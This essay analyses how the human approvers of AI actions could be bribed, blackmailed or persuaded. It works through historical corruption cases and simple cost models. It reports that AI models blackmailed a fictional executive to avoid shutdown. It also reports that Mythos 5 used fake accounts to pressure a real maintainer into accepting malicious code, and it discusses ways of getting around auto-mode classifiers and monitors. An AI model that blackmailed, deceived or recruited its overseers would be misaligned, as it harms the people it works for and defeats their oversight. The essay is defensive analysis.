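McMillan and Zoido reasonably conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, but a bribe's size is a poor measure of what a decision is worth. The case of Baruch Ivcher, who owned most of the second-largest channel, shows why. He says he turned down $19 million for control of its news. The government then stripped him of his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. The receipts include one for $5,000 from a judge in the Ivcher case and two for $3,000 from another. Nobody can tell whether these payments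 were for that ruling, but if they were, control of the channel cost a few thousand dollars after Ivcher had refused $19 million.

Montesinos's fall is better evidence of television's importance. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of him paying another politician $15,000. Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, showed it repeatedly until the larger channels followed, and the government collapsed. Montesinos had never bribed Channel N. He may have thought it too small to matter, or its owners may have been unwilling to sell. In either case, the prices he paid reflect his own view of who could hurt him, and he was wrong about Channel N.

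The same reasoning about prices applies to a company's approvers. Suppose five people can approve a request, and they would accept bribes of $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000. A briber who can choose where to send his request pays $100,000. If the company requires approval from any two of them, he pays $300,000. If it requires all five, he pays at least $1.5 million, and the last one he asks can demand much more.

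Choosing the approver at random helps too. A briber who has paid only the cheapest of five approvers then has a one in five chance of getting that approver, unless he can withdraw the request and resubmit it until he does. Montesinos could have sensitive cases in Peru's lower courts assigned to friendly judges. But a company can require too many signatures. The Defense Science Board complained that many people in military procurement could say "no" and few could say "yes", which gave power to anyone who had mastered the system, as Druyun had.

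### Receipts that no court would enforce

Montesinos had no legal remedy if a judge took his money and then ruled the wrong way, so he paid in monthly instalments. Anyone who broke a deal lost future income. He also made politicians sign a receipt and a written promise of loyalty, and he filmed people accepting cash. Each tape incriminated him too, but nobody could betray him safely. When the first tape came out, he told the television owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." The collection also made it dangerous for Fujimori to dismiss him.

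Montesinos used more than money to hold the network together. He blackmailed some people with films from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras. One member of the national elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter. Montesinos also talked constantly of friendship and teamwork, though it is hard to know whether anyone believed him.

The records that protected Montesinos were later used to convict his associates, and more than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges. An ordinary approval log would have been less useful to him, because it proves what someone decided but not that anybody paid for the decision. A briber who needs only one approval can therefore do without proof of the payment, but one who wants a lasting hold over the approver has to keep that proof separately, and investigators may find it.

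### What approvers of AI actions do in 2026

The best-documented approvers work in software. A programmer gives a task to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, and the agent asks permission for individual steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent Claude Code by default asked before running any command or changing any file, and that people gradually stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

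Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, so they can be quite critical when the decision seems to deserve it.

An experiment measured carelessness more directly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because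 it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

That check, called auto mode, became the default for many users in August 2026. A separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but personally checks each of Claude's comments on other people's work.

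People who approve payments have a narrower task. An AI system matches an invoice to an order and prepares the payment, and a member of the finance staff checks the amount and bank details against the company's records before releasing it. Many companies require a second signature above a certain sum. In model deployment, an AI agent might test a new version of a model and propose releasing it to customers, and an engineer reads the results and decides. Both kinds of approver see fewer requests than a programmer does, and each request usually matters more. Their approval rate could therefore be closer to the rate for plans than to the rate for single commands, but Anthropic's figures cover only software.

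### Why bribe someone who says yes anyway?

Anthropic's experiment suggests a reason not to worry about recruitment at all. If an approver lets through 86 per cent of dangerous commands, an attacker can submit one and wait for approval. Trying to recruit the approver could make things worse for the attacker, because the approver might report the attempt.

A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose an approval is worth $10 million to an attacker who has one chance to get it. If he tries to recruit the approver, there is an 80 per cent probability that he succeeds and a 20 per cent probability that the approver reports him and the attempt fails.

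| Harmful requests the approver stops | Success without recruiting | Success with recruiting | Most it is worth spending on recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86.4% | 80% | Nothing |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | $3 million |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | $7 million |

The objection is correct for approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, but the more careful an approver is, the more an attacker gains by recruiting them. A company that trains its approvers to spot bad requests should therefore expect some attackers to switch from trying to fool them to trying to bribe them.

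Routine consent also makes a corrupt approver harder to identify. Suppose one approver in 1,000 is corrupt and always approves the harmful request. If honest approvers let through 86 per cent of such requests, someone who approves one has only about a 1 in 860 chance of being corrupt. If they let through 10 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 100. An approver with careless colleagues has a believable excuse, so by the bribe condition he should accept a smaller bribe. Recruiters also have less need for bribes, because careless approvers may let the request through anyway.

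Recruiting an approver can still be worthwhile even if he is careless. Even a tired person would notice that some requests are wrong, such as a payment to an account in the approver's own name. Sometimes the attacker must avoid even one refusal, because it would start an investigation. He may also need the same person's approval many times, and with an 86 per cent chance each time, he would get ten approvals in a row only about 22 per cent of the time.

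An attacker may also want an approver to do more than approve requests. Druyun had her staff change the ratings, and she was closely involved when the Air Force dropped one of its requirements for a new bomb, one that Boeing was weak on. A recruited approver of AI actions could similarly loosen the rules about what the system may do without asking, or assure a worried colleague that a strange request is fine.

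Automatic checks make this kind of help more valuable. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers would have caught only six of those, so an inattentive human added almost nothing to its protection. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, but a user can get around this protection by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

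Judging by the experiment, an attacker who faces only the classifier would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. If he recruits somebody who can switch it off, his chance rises to 80 per cent under the assumptions in the table, which would justify spending up to $6.9 million. The objection is therefore strongest for people who click through hundreds of routine requests, which companies are now automating, and much weaker for the few people who can overrule the automatic check. A company could require the consent of a randomly chosen second person before anyone overrules the check.

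## Who would recruit an approver: a state, a colleague or the AI

A foreign intelligence service might want an approver to let an AI model's weights (the files that hold what it has learned) leave the company. A manager might want an unsafe release approved before a deadline. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might seek permission to work without monitoring. All three would need the same person's approval, but they have very different means of getting it.

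| Recruiter | What it can offer | What it can threaten | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Cash, citizenship, a cause | Exposure, relatives abroad, physical harm | Its identity and its payments, but not always the surveillance that comes first |
| A colleague or executive | Promotion, protection, friendship | A bad appraisal, dismissal, exclusion | The real reason for the request |
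| The AI system | Help with work, praise, arguments, any money it can reach | Exposure of things it has read | Its identity when it writes from outside accounts, but much less on systems the company monitors |

### What states have done so far

In November 2026, American prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen, with acting as an agent of Russia, stalking and identity document fraud. No court has tested the charges. The indictment describes the target only as a large defence technology company. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, says it is probably Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

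According to investigators, D'iu's handlers paid him $45,000 in cash, in three instalments. They sent him profiles of employees, including an executive, that listed their home addresses, relatives, career histories and "strengths and weaknesses". He allegedly knocked on doors posing as a food delivery driver to check who lived there, and photographed laptop screens in cafés near the company's offices. He also followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles, until she called the police. He told officers he had wanted to ask her on a date.

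The profiles look like the assessing stage of the recruitment cycle. But they would be just as useful for intimidation or hacking, and in Martin's account nobody accuses D'iu or his handlers of making an employee an offer or a demand. The case is better evidence that a state will pay to learn about a company's staff than that it was about to recruit one of them. It also shows that surveillance is risky for the state, because the people it watches may notice.

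AI companies are preparing for state espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). A former FBI official with nearly 24 years' service runs OpenAI's corporate security. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

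Locked doors protect approvals less than they protect secrets, because an approver is already allowed in the building. The companies hire former intelligence officers, which shows that they expect foreign states to target their staff, but not how often states try or whether they ever succeed.

Before its November listing, Anthropic also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its employees, Constantin reports. The warning appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public sale of shares and which the company first filed on 26 October. Anthropic also wrote that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there.

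The warning about pressure is weak evidence that anyone has pressured an Anthropic employee, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The remark about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has happened. MICE is of little use against these applicants, who would arrive with their loyalties already fixed. The British finding that such people cause few insider incidents dates from 2013, when far fewer companies hired people they had never met in person.

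One well-known case is not yet evidence about states. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

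Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyer says the man is related to the wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. Both accounts come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying The Wall Street Journal.

The complaint does not allege spying. On 24 November a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of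 Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

None of this public evidence includes a state recruiting an approver of AI actions. That could be because such recruitment is rare or because it is well hidden, since a good recruiter would avoid discovery.

### A colleague or an executive

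A colleague can approach the approver without a disguise because they already talk every day. In Herbig's recent group, 27 American spies were recruited by someone else, 11 of them by friends or relatives. Not all of these recruiters were workmates, but they had the same advantage over a foreign officer because the target already trusted them.

A manager who decides promotions can offer one without mentioning it. If that manager asks for a risky approval, the approver can infer the connection. No money changes hands, so an investigator would find no payment in bank records. Druyun's staff changed the ratings of Boeing's bid when she told them to, and there is no sign that she paid any of them.

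Shared loyalty makes the approval feel like a duty. A colleague might say that the whole team will lose their jobs if a release slips by a week. An approver who agrees may believe he is being loyal to his employer. In the bribery model, that belief lowers the moral cost *m*, possibly to zero, so even a small reward could be enough.

The case of Betty Vinson, an accountant at the American telephone company WorldCom, shows how authority can combine with both. *A Staffer Ordered to Commit Fraud Balked, Then Caved* (Pulliam, 2003) describes how in October 2000 her superiors told her to move $828 million out of a reserve account to make the company's costs look lower. She objected but made the entries, then decided to resign. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, told her that she had done nothing illegal and that he would take responsibility.

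Vinson stayed because she was her family's main earner. She kept making false entries for more than a year, and received a promotion and a pay rise. In 2005 a judge sentenced her to five months in prison. Sullivan's promise to take responsibility did not protect her, although he went to prison too.

MICE describes Vinson poorly. She had some fear of losing her salary, but nobody blackmailed her, and her promotion came after she had agreed. Deference to a superior explains more, but MICE has no category for it. Burkett's list of persuasion principles includes authority, which is one reason to use the list alongside MICE when training approvers.

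Two hospital experiments suggest that people are more likely to resist a harmful instruction when they know the subject and can talk to colleagues. Hofling and colleagues (1966), in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one started to comply before a researcher stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to their colleagues, and only 2 of 18 complied.

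Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. Either would be easy to provide for people who approve AI actions. They should understand what they are approving and be free to ask someone else about it. A company that forbids approvers to discuss pending requests, perhaps to stop them colluding, would remove the second protection.

An executive also has weaknesses as a recruiter, because the approver knows who asked and can insist on a written request. But reporting a boss is frightening, and the boss may control what happens to the report, as Peter Williams did when Trenchant let him oversee its leak investigation. An executive's instruction might also come from outside the company. That was the worry in the Nvidia case, although nobody has shown that it happened there.

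### AI blackmail in a fictional company

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that a misaligned AI inside an AI company could bribe, blackmail or persuade employees to help it. Most of the evidence that an AI system would try this comes from tests.

The best-known study is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which put 16 models from several developers into invented companies. In the blackmail scenario, the model could read and send a company's emails, and its instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It found in the emails that an executive was having an affair, and that he planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal.

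Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. All of these models are now old. A month earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had reported a rate of 84 per cent in a similar scenario.

Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goal, and had placed the affair among a small number of emails, where it was hard to miss. A real office has thousands of emails and offers many other things to try. The 96 per cent figure therefore shows that these models would resort to blackmail, which their developers had certainly not intended, when they had almost no other option. It doesn't show that an AI system facing replacement would usually do so.

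The models may also have treated the situation as possibly invented. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested. Tests may therefore understate how often a model would blackmail in real use, although what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

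The experiment measured only attempts at blackmail, because the executive was fictional and could not give in. An AI system about to be shut down has little to lose by carrying out its threat, which makes the threat easier to believe than a spy service's. But a real executive would be in a better position than John Vassall, the British clerk blackmailed by the KGB, because he may be able to have the AI disconnected within minutes, before it sends anything. His best response is therefore to tell someone immediately, and whether he will do that depends, again, on whether he would lose his job over an affair.

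Later training reduced this behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training older models on stories about AI systems behaving well, or on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases resembling the test. Its test scores improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A model can evidently learn not to blackmail a fictional executive without becoming more trustworthy in general. A good score on a well-known test is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness once developers can train for it.

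### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026 an AI system pressured a real person whose approval it needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether several models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. It later found that in 10 of 122 runs a model had acted without permission against real people and organisations.

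Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs, out of 43 in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other models together accounted for one, out of 79. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI listed 19 separate unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

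In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). A maintainer decides which changes go into a program, so this person was effectively an approver, though they worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic. AISI said in a statement quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service, that the maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

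AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, and asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. A company that used the same model with its normal safeguards on and no access to the open internet would have been much less exposed. But nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive a stranger, which makes this more worrying than the blackmail experiment, where the researchers had all but given the model the means to blackmail.

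*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, replayed the situation in simulations to examine whether the model could be excused for thinking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but less striking results.

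Newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the cause is awareness of testing, the newer models might behave worse at work than in tests.

Mythos 5 tried to convince the maintainer that the code was good and that other people were waiting for it. Strictly speaking, this was deception with social proof rather than recruitment, since it could have fooled an honest maintainer who had no motive to betray the project. The maintainer protected the project by looking carefully at the code. Anthropic's own experiment with dangerous commands found that many approvers of routine AI actions don't look carefully.

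In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, reported that he had rejected a contribution from an AI agent and that the agent then published a blog post attacking him. A person had described how the agent should behave, but outsiders can't establish how far that person steered it. Shambaugh did not change his decision, but the case shows that someone who refuses an AI system's request can be publicly attacked for it, even if he has no secrets to expose.

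### What AI persuasion studies measure

An AI system with no money to offer an approver and no damaging secrets to use against them can still try to persuade them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, a demanding measure because the people who agreed had to part with money.

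Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) studied a slower approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, users' opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation with the chatbot moved opinion by 21 points.

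These results are mildly reassuring for a company that keeps records of its AI systems' conversations. Concentrated, open argument worked, and a monitor could recognise it quite easily. Hidden persuasion would have been much harder to spot, but it barely worked. However, this was one experiment on economic policy, and covert persuasion might work better on a subject that comes up every day, such as whether a particular safety check is worth the delay.

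Neither study measured willingness to betray a trust. Donors give their own money to a purpose most people admire and risk nothing, whereas an approver would be giving away something that belongs to the employer and could lose a career. Changing one's mind about an economic policy is easier still, because it requires no action. Persuading someone that a rule is silly is also different from persuading them to break it and falsify the log. Many of Montes's fellow students, for example, shared her views but did not become spies.

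An experiment that measured betrayal properly would be hard to run ethically. Researchers could give volunteers a small responsibility, such as guarding another participant's bonus, and have an AI system ask them to abuse that trust. This would at least involve somebody else's interests, but with $20 at stake and a researcher in charge, many volunteers might assume that betraying the other participant was an expected part of the experiment.

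Real crimes are little more help. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion called Sarai that he was an assassin. It replied, "I'm impressed." When he said he believed his purpose was to kill the British queen, it called this "very wise". Police arrested him in 2021 in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement had played a part. Chail was mentally ill and already had the idea, so the chatbot seems to have strengthened his intention rather than created it. Its praise is still a clear example of an AI system appealing to ego.

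### How an AI agent could pay people

Krook points out that if a user gives an AI agent a payment card or login details, it can hire people on freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, send them instructions and pay them when they finish. RentAHuman is a website created in 2025 for AI agents to hire people for physical tasks. In one advertisement from February 2026, the task was to meet a man called David outside a club in Barcelona, with a cold Pepsi.

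RentAHuman is closer to a demonstration than a labour market, and some users have called it a scam. But it shows that an AI system can get people to do things for money without having a body or a bank account of its own. People hired this way may not know what the task is for, and Krook is mainly concerned with who is legally responsible if it turns out to be a crime. A bribed approver would have less of an excuse, because he would know what he had approved.

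The money an AI spends still belongs to someone, who will eventually see a statement. An agent with a card limit of $2,000 a month could not buy the loyalty of someone with a career to lose. An agent that handles a company's invoices has access to far more, but someone has to approve the payments, so to bribe its approver with company funds it would first have to get the payment past that approver or a colleague. This is a good reason not to let the same AI system both request approvals and spend freely.

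A misaligned AI might instead promise a reward later, when it has more freedom or resources. The bribery model can show what such a promise is worth. Let *s* be the chance that the money ever arrives. The approver would then accept a bribe *b* if

s(1 − p)b > pL + m

where *p*, *L* and *m* mean the same as before. The table again uses a loss of $5 million and a moral cost of $1 million.

| Chance that the money arrives | Smallest bribe at 20% detection | Smallest bribe at 50% detection |
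|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.5m | $7m |
| 50% | $5m | $14m |
| 10% | $25m | $70m |

A state that pays in advance and meets its agents out of sight might be in the top left of the table. An AI system that promises rewards far in the future, on a monitored company computer, is nearer the bottom right and would have to promise 28 times what the state pays.

An AI system can promise $70 million at no cost, but a larger promise is less believable. If doubling the sum halves the chance of getting it, the higher offer is worth no more to the approver. He also has no way to enforce the deal, since he can't take an AI system to court and its developer may retrain or replace it before the reward is due. Ames didn't receive all of his money either, but the KGB had a reason to pay him because it needed a reputation for looking after its agents.

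Small favours are a more plausible inducement. An AI assistant may write an approver's reports, prepare him for meetings and catch his mistakes before his manager sees them. Burkett's principle of reciprocation suggests that he could come to feel he owes it something, particularly if he is already attached to it. An auditor would not treat this help as a bribe, because providing it is the assistant's job. An employer can reduce the problem by having approvers check the actions of a different AI system from the one that helps them with their work.

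### Monitoring and the freedom to report

A company can keep every message an AI system sends on the company's network and have another AI system search them for offers, threats and pleas for secrecy. Montes's employer could not have monitored her lunches with her Cuban handlers in this way. The company loses this advantage if an AI system can reach the approver through a private account under a false name, as Mythos 5 tried to reach the maintainer. Blocking unsupervised internet access therefore protects approvers from recruitment, in addition to protecting computers.

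Approvers can also report an AI system more safely than they could report most other recruiters. It can't arrest their relatives or write their appraisals, and reporting it doesn't betray a friend, although someone fond of it may feel otherwise. The AI therefore takes a considerable risk each time it tries to recruit someone.

Suppose that 1 per cent of approvers would accept an AI system's offer, 39 per cent would report it and the rest would ignore it. The 39 per cent figure is the highest reporting rate in MITRE's experiment with messages from foreign recruiters. If the system approaches one approver after another, somebody will report it before anybody accepts in 39 cases out of 40. Even if only 10 per cent would report the offer, a report will come first in 10 cases out of 11.

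The calculation assumes the system picks its targets at random. A system that had read years of a company's messages could choose the approver with the largest debts or the bitterest complaints, and might need only one attempt. It could also approach one person at each of many companies that use it. Each employer would then see at most one odd incident, so companies should report these incidents to the model's developer, who can see the pattern.

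An approver who receives a suspicious request may not be able to tell which kind of recruiter is behind it. An apparent colleague could be an AI system, and an AI agent could be carrying out a foreign state's instructions. Calling the colleague on a known number would expose an impostor. But a real executive who wants an improper approval would confirm the request, so the approver also needs someone to consult whom that executive can't fire.

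## Which motive would most likely turn an approver

A company that can't guard equally against every motive has to decide which to take most seriously. No published ranking or expert survey appears to settle this for people who approve AI actions. AIWI, a non-profit that works on employee protections in the AI industry, surveys staff at AI companies about how they raise concerns, but not about what might tempt them.

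### What experts have ranked

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts to score the importance of possible security projects from −10 to 100. Government-style background checks for sensitive staff averaged 24, and the experts disagreed about them more than usual. Rules for how AI systems interact with the outside world averaged 46. These scores compare protections and don't measure motives.

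*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts thought even the least capable attackers could quite easily get secrets through people. But staff can give away a research idea by accident at a conference, whereas a corrupt approval is deliberate.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, come closest to ranking the motives. They ask who might secretly tamper with an AI model so that it works badly or serves somebody else. For insiders, they name ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance. They give financially motivated groups a low priority because tampering pays much less than ransomware or model theft.

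That argument is fair for criminal gangs but weaker for insiders, because a state could want the tampering for strategic reasons and still pay an employee in cash. "Foreign recruitment" describes who is recruiting, and a foreign service could use any of the four motives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives nearly the same list without ranking it.

The possibility that the AI system itself might recruit insiders gets even less attention. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared one safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with British guidance on insider risk. The safety case did not address the possibility that the AI might influence employees.

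### Four steps to a corrupt approval

Without a published ranking, one way to compare the motives is to estimate how likely an attempt using each one is to succeed. Some approvers have to be willing to seriously consider an appeal to the motive, and a recruiter has to reach one of them. The appeal then has to produce the approval the recruiter wants, and the arrangement has to stay hidden long enough for the action to take effect. An attempt fails if any of these four steps fails, so it makes sense to multiply their chances.

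All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Motive | Open to it | Reached | Gives the approval | Stays hidden | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0075 |
| Ideology | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0146 |
| Compromise | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0045 |
| Ego or grievance | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0105 |

Ideology ranks first, although the fewest approvers are open to it, because someone who believes in the action wants to approve it and there is no payment to trace. Many more people have a secret or a grievance, but a recruiter has to discover the secret, and an aggrieved employee may complain or resign instead. The products assume a determined attempt on every approver, which makes them far higher than any real rate of betrayal, so only their order matters.

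That order could easily change. If 10 per cent of approvers are open to money and 1 per cent to ideology, money rises to 0.015 and ideology falls to 0.0049. That puts money first, ego second and ideology third, just ahead of compromise. Both changes are plausible, since nobody has measured either percentage.

The calculation is more useful for locating a disagreement than for resolving it, and even good data might not settle which motive ranks first. Ego overtakes ideology if openness to ideology drops below about 2.2 per cent and the other numbers stay the same. But a survey of 1,000 approvers who all answered honestly could only narrow the true figure to between 2 and 4 per cent. Small errors also compound when multiplied. If each of the four guesses for compromise should have been 50 per cent higher, its product would be 0.023, the highest in the table.

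### Problems with the four steps

A recruiter who can choose a target needs only one willing approver, so how common a motive is may hardly matter. In a company with 200 approvers, a motive that would turn 1 per cent of them would turn two people, which is enough if the recruiter can identify them and get the request to one of them. How common the motive is matters much more when the company assigns requests at random. Approvers' openness to recruitment also changes when they divorce or lose money, which is a reason to repeat background checks, as Gekker and colleagues recommend.

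Most of the recent American spies volunteered, so reach is a strange thing to measure. According to an article published by the CIA, the internet has also made it much easier for would-be spies to find customers and for intelligence services to find candidates. A better definition of reach would be the chance that insider and buyer find each other, whoever moves first. Even then, an approver who acts from conviction or resentment may need no buyer, because she can just approve something harmful that an AI system proposes. The figures of 0.6 for ideology and 0.5 for grievance may therefore be too low.

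Which motive would turn an approver depends heavily on what the approval is for. Greed was the main reason for insider crime in American financial services, according to CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004). In one case, two credit union employees with authority to update credit reports began making updates for money, and the fraud losses passed $215,000. In attacks on critical infrastructure, however, revenge was the most frequently reported motive, usually after something had gone wrong at work, according to Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles*.

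The difference makes sense because changing a credit report is worth money to somebody, whereas damaging an employer's systems often benefits nobody. Approving a false supplier payment resembles the credit union case, while letting an AI system delete the company's backups is closer to sabotage. A company should therefore rank the motives separately for each important type of approval.

Secrecy may not matter much either. Gekker and colleagues point out that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes, and an arrest a month later wouldn't recover it. If every motive scores 1 for staying hidden, ideology still leads with 0.0162, followed by ego at 0.0150, money at 0.0125 and compromise at 0.0090. The approver still cares about being caught afterwards, but that affects the price he asks.

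The four chances also depend on one another, so multiplying them is correct only if each figure describes the people who got through the previous step, not the average approver. Someone with large debts is more open to money and probably also easier to find. If a recruiter can reach half of all approvers but 80 per cent of those who are open to money, the product for money rises to 0.012, ahead of ego. Believers who talk about their cause are easy to find but also easy to suspect, so for them the effect can go either way.

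### The case for money

Money is the most common motive in the American records in every period. It also works in more cases than the other motives, because a recruiter can use it to buy any kind of approval from anyone who wants money, and can raise the offer until it is enough. An appeal to ideology works only if the action serves the approver's cause, and blackmail works only if the approver has a secret.

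The records are weaker evidence than they look. They describe people who were caught, mostly for selling secrets, and some who took money may really have wanted to feel successful. The difference between these motives matters little to a recruiter, who doesn't need to know whether the cash pays a debt or soothes the approver's pride.

### The case for sincere conviction

An appeal to conviction requires no payment or threat, so an approver who hears only an argument has nothing obvious to report. If anyone questions the decision later, he can defend it sincerely. An AI system can also produce arguments at almost no expense, and AI has already out-persuaded debate champions.

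Dassanayake and colleagues describe how this might happen inside an AI company. A system working on safety research first earns trust by being useful. It then asks for wider access, and when a researcher hesitates, it replies that each day of delay could mean avoidable suffering. Employees might also come to believe that the system deserves moral consideration and that the safety restrictions are unjust to it. They could then campaign on its behalf in good faith, without being bribed.

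But an approver who is honestly persuaded has little reason to hide his reasoning. He can write the argument in the log, where a colleague may spot the flaw. To betray his employer, he must also decide that the employer has no right to stop him. The persuasion experiments measured opinions and donations, and neither requires that decision.

The figure of 0.9 for producing the approval suits a committed believer such as Ana Montes much better than someone an AI system has only recently persuaded. If only 30 per cent of persuaded approvers would go behind their employer's back, the product for ideology falls to 0.0049, which puts it third. Ideology is therefore a strong candidate for approvers who already distrust the rules, but a much weaker one for everybody else.

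### The case for mixtures

Most of the recent American spies had more than one motive. A recruiter can also combine bribes with threats, for reasons Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) explain in *Plata o Plomo?*. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels offered judges.

In their model, a group wants a favour from an official. Let *c* be what the favour costs the official, including guilt and the risk of getting caught. Let *b* be the bribe for agreeing and *t* the harm the group will do him if he refuses, both expressed in money. He agrees if

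b + t ≥ c

Each dollar of harm the group can credibly threaten therefore saves it a dollar in bribes. The group pays the bribe only if the official agrees, and bears the expense of punishing him only if he refuses. Some officials will always refuse, perhaps because they are incorruptible or being watched, and the group can't tell in advance which ones.

Suppose that the favour costs the official $2 million, as it did for the approver in the earlier bribery example, and that half of all officials always refuse. Large bribes are hard to hide and serious threats are hard to carry out, so assume that delivering a bribe or punishment worth *x* million dollars costs the group *x*² million dollars.

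| | Bribe only | Bribe and threat |
|---|---|---|
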